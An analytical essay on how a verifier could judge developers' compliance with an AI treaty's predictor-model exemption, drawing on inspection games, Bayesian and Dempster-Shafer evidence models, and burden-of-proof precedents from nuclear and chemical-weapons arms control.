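von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives formulas for an inspector with a limited number of visits. The simplest case has two months and one visit. Suppose an undetected violation costs the verifier 1 and benefits the developer by the same amount, a detected one does the reverse, and a visit in the right month always detects a violation. If the verifier always visits in the first month, the developer can safely cheat in the second. If it always waits, the developer can cheat in the first.

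The solution is to visit in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. A developer that cheats in the first month is caught a third of the time, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A developer that waits can cheat safely only if the visit has already happened, which has probability 1/3, so its average gain is also 1/3 and it can't exploit the schedule by choosing when to cheat.

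In equilibrium the developer also chooses at random, cheating in the first month with probability 1/3. If it waits and sees that the visit has been used, it cheats in the second month. The total probability of a violation is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. This number serves as the verifier's prior, but it comes from the rewards, penalties and number of visits rather than from past violations.

Committing to a random inspection schedule also helps. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can do this and detected violations hurt both sides, the inspected party will act legally as long as any visits remain. The verifier therefore benefits from keeping a visit in reserve.

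### Networks for warhead inspections

Real inspections involve many connected uncertainties, and a single formula soon becomes unmanageable. A Bayesian network represents these uncertainties as a diagram. Each node is an uncertain fact, with arrows leading to it from the facts it depends on and a table giving its probability for each combination of their values. New evidence about one fact then changes the probabilities of others. If two checks are dependent, the modeller has to show this explicitly as a shared cause.

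Beaumont, Evans and colleagues applied the method to a simple inspection in *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control*. Beaumont, Day and colleagues modelled a more realistic one in *An in-depth case study*, based on equipment that Britain and Norway developed together. A host state presents a closed box that supposedly contains a nuclear weapon. A device called an information barrier measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light, which protects the weapon's design. The host builds a pool of these devices. The inspectors choose one or two to use and take some of the others away to check for tampering, but they may not examine any that they have used.

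In the model, a host can cheat by tampering with the devices, putting a substitute plutonium source in the box, or both. The overall probability that the inspectors find tampering ranges from almost zero, if the host uses only the substitute source, to 19.7%, if it tampers. A clean examination of the devices is therefore only weak evidence that the host did not cheat with the substitute source alone.

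The meaning of the green light also depends on the portal monitor, a radiation detector at the exits that is supposed to stop the host from bringing in a substitute source. If the inspectors have found no tampering, the probability of a green light in the model is 56.1% when the monitor works and 78.9% when it does not. An observed rate of 60% would imply a 17.1% chance that the monitor had failed.

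The modellers acknowledge that many of the probabilities in the model are guesses, so they replace a doubtful number with a range and calculate the result for every value in it. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) distinguishes conclusions that must hold for every permitted set of numbers from those that may hold for some. For example, taking away five devices instead of one nearly always improves the chance of finding a tamper. If the inspectors are highly skilled in both cases, the chance must improve, by between 3 and 14 percentage points. It might not improve if the choice is between examining five devices badly and examining one very well.

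The same reasoning applies to the AI example if we keep the 10% prior and the four published rates but allow any degree of dependence between the checks. If both checks are clean, the probability of a violation is at most 2.8%, which is below the 5% threshold, because only 200 of the 10,000 developers are violators who pass the record check. If the audit flags the model but the records are clean, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 11%, so the verifier needs to learn how the checks are related before it decides.

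Two papers from American national laboratories take different approaches to missing data. Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence*, keep the Bayesian framework, combining a prior level of trust with data from several monitoring technologies. They simulate streams of data to see how errors in each component affect confidence in the conclusion. They note that this statistical confidence is separate from the US State Department's determinations about compliance.

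Newton (2024), in *Hints and Evidence*, criticises evaluations that add up the strengths and weaknesses of each component, because they ignore the relationships between components. Newton proposes Dempster–Shafer theory, which needs no prior and lets some of the evidence support no conclusion. Suppose a record check gives a clean result. There is an 80% chance that the check worked properly, in which case the result shows compliance, and a 20% chance that someone compromised it, in which case the result is worthless. The theory assigns 80% to compliance, nothing to violation and 20% to "unknown".

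If a second, independent check is 50% reliable and also comes back clean, the unknown share falls to 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%. But if the second check can only work when the first one does, the unknown share stays at 20%. Dempster–Shafer theory doesn't need a prior, but it still has to account for dependence between checks.

### Planning for the worst case

Some inspection planners do without a prior by assuming that the other side is cheating and will attack the weakest check. They then choose the scheme that does best under that assumption. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), *Inspection Games over Time*, the economist Akira Okada explains the practical appeal. If the inspector presumes illegal behaviour and both sides care only about how soon it is detected, the best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. A model of how to deter violations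 also needs political judgements about what each outcome is worth.

Worst-case rules suit the design of a verification system. Suppose the record check catches 95% of fabricated checkpoints and 20% of disguised recordings. If the check were scored by its average, the verifier could improve the score by catching 99% of fabricated checkpoints. With a worst-case rule, the verifier would instead spend the money on disguised recordings, where going from 20% to 40% would double the detection rate it can guarantee. A worst-case rule also makes sense against a state with the skill and time to study every check.

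The rules work less well for judging a particular developer. If the verifier presumes guilt, no evidence can persuade it otherwise. *Inspector Leadership*, another chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified*, questions the assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, and in practice the vast majority of inspected parties choose to comply. A method that ignores this will tend to accept too many false accusations and may credit the cheater with knowledge and skill that few developers have.

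The main objection to Bayesian weighting is that AI violations have no base rate. No binding agreement of this kind has existed, so nobody can count how often developers break one, and the 10% in the example is invented. Rival governments would also choose very different priors. After a flagged audit and clean records, a government that started at 50% would end at 38%, and one that started at 1% would end at 0.6%. O'Neill points out that both could be reasoning correctly. They could still agree on the likelihood ratio, so a verifier might report that and let each government choose its own prior.

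The missing base rate matters less for some decisions than for others. With independent checks and a 5% threshold, the verifier should accuse a developer with two clean results only if the prior is above 34%. If the record check raises a flag, it should accuse at any prior above about 0.3%, whatever the audit result. The verifier needs a precise prior only when the audit raises a flag and the records are clean, because the decision then changes at a prior of 7.9%. A verifier that refuses to name a prior still implies one by its decisions. At the same threshold, if it ignored a flag from the record check with no audit result, it would be acting as if the prior were below about 0.13%.

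A verifier can combine the two approaches by putting the worst-case hit rate into Bayes' rule. If the record check catches only 20% of the violators who use the best available disguise, a flag raises a 10% suspicion to 53% instead of 82%, and a clean result lowers it to 8.3% instead of 2.2%. This guards against overconfidence, but 8.3% is still above the 5% threshold, so a developer could pass the record check and still be accused. To clear anyone on the records alone, the verifier would need a better check. Even then, the worst case covers only the methods of cheating that the verifier has thought of.

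## Burden and standard of proof: who must show what

When an audit flags a model but the training records are clean, the verifier can remain unsure, and further analysis may never remove the doubt. The developer will still either keep its exemption or lose it, so someone has to decide in advance how to treat that doubt.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be to support a finding. A duty to keep and produce records affects what evidence exists, and a party can have this duty even if the other side bears the burden of proof. In a civil lawsuit, for example, a company may have to give its files to a claimant who still has to prove the case. If the company fails to hand them over, the court may treat the failure as evidence against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference.

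### How strong the evidence must be

Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which they do not define as a number. With the 10% prior and illustrative error rates used earlier, a flag from the weight audit alone raises the probability of a violation to 25%, which fails both standards. A flag from the record check raises it to 82%, which meets the civil standard but probably not the criminal one.

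Investigative bodies that do not pass sentence often use a lower standard of proof. In April 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the organisation's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. A finding on this moderate standard was enough to start the process, and Syria's failure to make the declaration then became part of the case against it.

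Inspectors usually don't make the final judgement. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft explains that under the main American–Soviet treaties an inspection team could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because a judgement might need information from other sources. Ifft also advises international bodies to be careful about certifying compliance, since they may not have visited the right site at the right time.

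Technical evidence doesn't set the standard of proof. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

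### What the IAEA has to show

Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement for nuclear material, its Board of Governors may report a state to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board doesn't have to show that material went into a weapon. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators chose this wording because they thought inspectors were unlikely ever to prove diversion.

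Taken alone, that wording would allow the Board to report almost any state. But according to Carlson, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board also can't infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what some material was for. It needs evidence that diversion more likely than not took place.

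The burden of proof can shift during a case. Carlson's earlier article, *Defining Noncompliance*, argues that once inspectors find significant undeclared material whose purpose is not clearly peaceful, the state must show that it had no weapons purpose. This presumption is not automatic in practice. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material, but the Board did not find either in non-compliance, and Carlson attributes such reporting failures partly to poor training and weak regulators. Goldschmidt's *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009) counters that both states were effectively non-compliant and that the Board's response caused confusion.

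Lawyers also disagree about how much a state must prove. In Joyner and Ford's *IAEA Legal Standards*, Ford reports Joyner's view that Iran's safeguards agreement covers only declared material, so the IAEA exceeds its authority if it demands assurance that nothing undeclared exists. Ford replies that a duty to accept safeguards on "all" material includes undeclared material. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by stating that the verifier may investigate undeclared training as well as the declared run.

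The IAEA makes this distinction in its conclusions. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others that had accepted the same wider inspection powers, it could conclude this only for declared material. An AI verifier could likewise confirm that a declared run met the exemption without confirming that there were no hidden runs.

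### Refused access and genuine obstacles

Refusing access can be a breach in itself. The International Group on Global Security's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) warns that a record of small refusals, such as keeping out an inspector, could amount to a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the treaty. Carlson similarly concludes that, under safeguards, if a state's refusal stops the agency from doing its work, the Board need not decide whether the state was hiding anything.

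The harder case is a state that claims it cannot cooperate. When the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, it also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Iran later argued that the Israeli and American attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

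Iran's argument has some force, since the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. But the agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Apart from three units at Bushehr, it had no access to any of them during the period its report covers, and bomb damage cannot explain why. In the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain and its partners acknowledged the safety problem but argued that Iran could arrange inspections when it wanted to. By November the same dispute had led the United States, Britain, France and Germany to accuse Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

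Carlson distinguishes temporarily denying access from refusing to cooperate. A state may have good reason to keep inspectors out of a dangerous site for a time, but it must promptly help them find another way to do their work. If it makes no good-faith effort to do so, it is refusing to cooperate. The same test would suit a developer whose data centre has burned down or whose logs a hacker has erased.

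### Iraq and the Corfu Channel

The Security Council placed a much heavier burden on Iraq. In resolution 687 (1991), it gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons and required their destruction under international supervision. In resolution 1441 (2002), it demanded a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration within 30 days. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Iraq had few records of the weapons it had destroyed, so it could not meet that burden even where its account was true. A verifier should therefore impose record-keeping duties before the events that the records are meant to prove.

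The International Court of Justice took a different approach in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain had little access to evidence of what Albania knew. In its 1949 judgment, the court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof, but did allow Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, because it had watched the strait closely and lookouts on the coast could have seen minelaying.

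An AI verifier taking the equivalent approach would keep the burden of proof but build its case from unexplained chip-hours, staff interviews and traces in the weights. The court's demanding standard limits this approach, because an 82% probability leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt.

The court also asked Britain for certain naval orders, which Britain refused to produce on security grounds. The court drew no conclusions from that refusal beyond what the events themselves showed.

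### Duties to keep and hand over records

The IAEA's model agreement requires each state to run an accounting system that allows the agency to verify its nuclear material. The EU's AI Act imposes a comparable duty on companies that sell general-purpose AI models, which must document each model's training process, data and computing power. If those documents are not enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act thus gives one regulator access to both records and models. A company can be fined for a missing record, but the Act creates no automatic presumption about how the company trained the model.

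Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a person suing over harm from a defective product, including software, must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the defendant can try to rebut this. A treaty could borrow this arrangement, in which the burden of proof starts with the accuser but shifts if the other side withholds evidence.

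American federal courts are more forgiving about lost electronic records. Under their rules of civil procedure, a judge may presume that lost data was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. This rule protects careless but honest companies, but in an AI inspection it would also protect a skilled violator, because the verifier would have to prove intent using the developer's own systems.

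A missing log should count more heavily against a developer when honest developers rarely lose theirs. Suppose 5% of compliant developers and 30% of violators report that their logs are missing. A missing log then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 and raises a 10% probability of a violation to 40%. If requiring sealed backup copies reduced the rate among compliant developers to 0.5%, the ratio would be 60 and the probability would rise to 87%. The same adverse inference would then meet the civil standard without any change to the burden or standard of proof.

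Backing up checkpoints is cheap compared with training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 2,000 terabytes. At the price Baker and colleagues cite, $90 for a two-terabyte drive, the storage would cost $90,000. Exact re-runs need extra data about the state of training, which could multiply the cost several times, but the total would still be small compared with a $100 million training run.

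Records of what users asked a model raise a different problem, because they may contain medical or classified information. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or having the verifier pick a random sample using hashes alone.

### Three rules for the predictor exemption

An agreement that exempts models trained only to predict could deal with doubt in three ways:

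- **Proof rule:** the developer keeps the exemption unless the verifier proves a violation on the balance of probabilities.
- **Record rule:** the developer loses the exemption unless it produces an authenticated training record.
- **Inspection rule:** a gap in the record triggers a closer inspection before anyone makes a finding.

A developer could lose the exemption without having cheated. But a model trained for months on thousands of chips would probably exceed any limit on agents, so the agreement would have to specify what happens next. It could require the developer to shelve the model without further penalty.

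#### The developer honestly loses its logs

If 1,000 of the 10,000 developers are violators, then at the loss rates above, 450 compliant developers and 300 violators report missing logs. All 750 lose the exemption under the record rule. Under the proof rule, they all keep it without other evidence, because the probability that any one of them is a violator is only 40%.

Under the inspection rule, the verifier looks for backups, fingerprints published before the loss, chip logs and staff who remember the run. If the code, data and neighbouring checkpoints survive, it can re-run the missing segment. Suppose this investigation clears 90% of the compliant developers and leaves the other 10% unresolved. Suppose also that it exposes 60% of the violators, wrongly clears 10% and leaves 30% unresolved.

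| Rule | Compliant developers who lose the exemption | Violators who keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof rule | 0 | 300 |
| Record rule | 450 | 0 |
| Inspection rule, remaining doubt counts against the developer | 45 | 30 |
| Inspection rule, remaining doubt counts in its favour | 0 | 120 |

The inspection rule does much better than either alternative, but it must still assign the burden of proof in the 135 unresolved cases. Two-thirds of the developers in those cases are violators, so an adverse inference at that stage would meet the civil standard of proof.

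These figures assume that violators don't adapt. Under the proof rule, more of them would falsely claim to have lost their logs. Up to 450 could do so before a missing log made a violation more likely than not. Under the record rule, violators would have a strong incentive to forge a record, so the zero in the table depends on the verifier detecting every forgery.

#### The developer claims secrecy

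Under the proof rule, a developer could withhold its data and code and still keep the exemption, especially if the verifier followed the court in Corfu Channel and drew no inference from secrecy. The record rule would make the developer disclose them or lose the exemption, and a rival state might use that rule to obtain valuable code. Developers could avoid this choice if the verifier accepted the result of an automated test run in a sealed facility, but many such tests are not ready.

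Daley describes a cycle that can worsen this dispute. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and its rivals then demand more intrusive access. Daley proposes "filterability", which means the inspected side should be able to check what the monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. Nobody has shown that this would work across a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

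The inspection rule lets the two sides negotiate how the verifier sees the evidence before anyone draws a conclusion from its absence. The developer might propose a sealed test, a neutral laboratory or an examination by its own staff under joint supervision. If the developer rejected every reasonable method, Carlson's test of good faith would justify treating the refusal as a breach. The verifier would also have to show that its methods protected secrets, because otherwise an honest developer would have good reason to refuse.

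#### The model comes from weights of unknown origin

If the developer downloaded a model whose maker had published no training records, then trained it further only to predict, the developer would probably keep the exemption under the proof rule. A developer could then easily cheat by training an agent, publishing its weights anonymously, downloading them and finishing with a stage of harmless training.

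Under the record rule, the developer would lose the exemption because it never had the history of its starting weights. Developers that rely on open models might object that this excludes them for someone else's poor record-keeping, but they can choose starting weights with a known history. The verifier could help by keeping a register of accepted starting models, including some published before the agreement.

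Closer inspection of the weights is least useful when the training transcript is missing. The verifier could contact the maker, compare the weights with known public models and test the model's behaviour. But if the maker can't be found, inspection can't recreate the transcript, and most weight tests need an authentic earlier checkpoint. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on which party the remaining doubt counts against.

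#### The audit flags the model but the records are clean

Under the proof rule, the developer keeps its exemption because the probability of a violation was about 6% if the two checks were independent and 2% if they shared a weakness, far below the civil standard. It also keeps the exemption under the record rule, because it has produced an authenticated record. A developer skilled enough to forge such a record would therefore benefit from the record rule, even though that rule looks stricter, unless a serious conflict with other evidence also suspended the exemption.

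The inspection rule has a similar weakness if only a gap in the records can trigger it, since clean records have no gap. The agreement would also have to let a conflict between the checks trigger it, which could create a lot of work. With independent checks, 1,884 of the 10,000 developers would have a flagged audit and clean records, and only 120 of them would be violators. The verifier would need a first step that takes less work than a full investigation, such as repeating the audit with a different test. If that cleared four-fifths of the compliant developers, about 350 of them would remain for a full investigation, along with any violators who also failed the second test.

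### Objections to inspecting first

One objection is that inspection takes time, which favours a violator. A finding made after the developer has trained and copied an agent comes too late to prevent much. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid process for challenges. The agreement could also set a deadline and suspend the exemption during an investigation, though the delay would also harm an honest developer.

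Political pressure could also prevent inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request challenge inspections of a country with a powerful patron. They propose that anomalies in computing use should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Automatic triggers would also protect developers from selective accusations, provided that both sides tested the false-alarm rate first. Otherwise, a rival might design a trigger that gave it frequent excuses to inspect.

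A third difficulty is deciding whom any remaining doubt should count against. A sensible approach is to count it against whoever could most easily have prevented it. If the developer had a clear duty to keep a checkpoint and no backup survives, the doubt should count against the developer. It should count against the verifier if the only evidence is a flag from a test with a 20% false-alarm rate, because the verifier chose the test. Training from before the agreement needs separate treatment, because nobody had told the developer what to keep.

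### Graded responses to ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence, each of which could have its own standard of proof.

**Clarification.** The verifier asks the developer to explain an anomaly, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. The anomaly is enough reason to ask. The International Group on Global Security recounts that in August 1997 a small seismic event near Russia's northern test site raised fears of a nuclear explosion. Experts concluded that it was an earthquake after consultations between the United States and Russia and a review of more data.

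In a focused investigation, the verifier examines the doubtful site, staff or training run more intensively, for example by re-running more segments. The expense of an investigation also gives developers a reason to keep better records. The verifier may also have to check whether the test itself is accurate. American analysts once believed that some Soviet nuclear tests exceeded an agreed limit, but they had overestimated the explosions by relying on data from Nevada, where rock absorbs more seismic energy than at the Soviet site. In 1988 the two countries set off one explosion each and measured both with on-site instruments. An AI verifier could similarly try a disputed audit on a model with a known history.

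If the developer cooperates, access could be more intrusive. The tests could reveal more than a yes or no, or people could examine the records directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the developer's own relevant employees and let the verifier read the code only later. They warn that even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm, so the verifier should first have stronger evidence than a single unreliable flag.

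In extreme cases, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, with the developer switching off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. A pause would stop a violation on declared machines but not one in a hidden data centre, and it would not recall a model the developer had already copied. Because the harm could be imminent, the verifier might have to order a pause before trying milder steps.

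When a case is unresolved, the enforcing parties could apply part of a penalty, or apply the full one with some probability. Baker and colleagues intend this to deter a developer from splitting a large violation into many small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. But it would also penalize some innocent developers. In the example, 45 of the 135 unresolved cases were compliant.

The verifier could reduce that risk by considering the incidents together. One missing log raised the probability of a violation from 10% to 40%. If the same developer lost a second log and the losses were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 6 × 6 = 36, and the probability would reach 80%. The verifier would first have to check that the two logs had not been stored on the same faulty drive.
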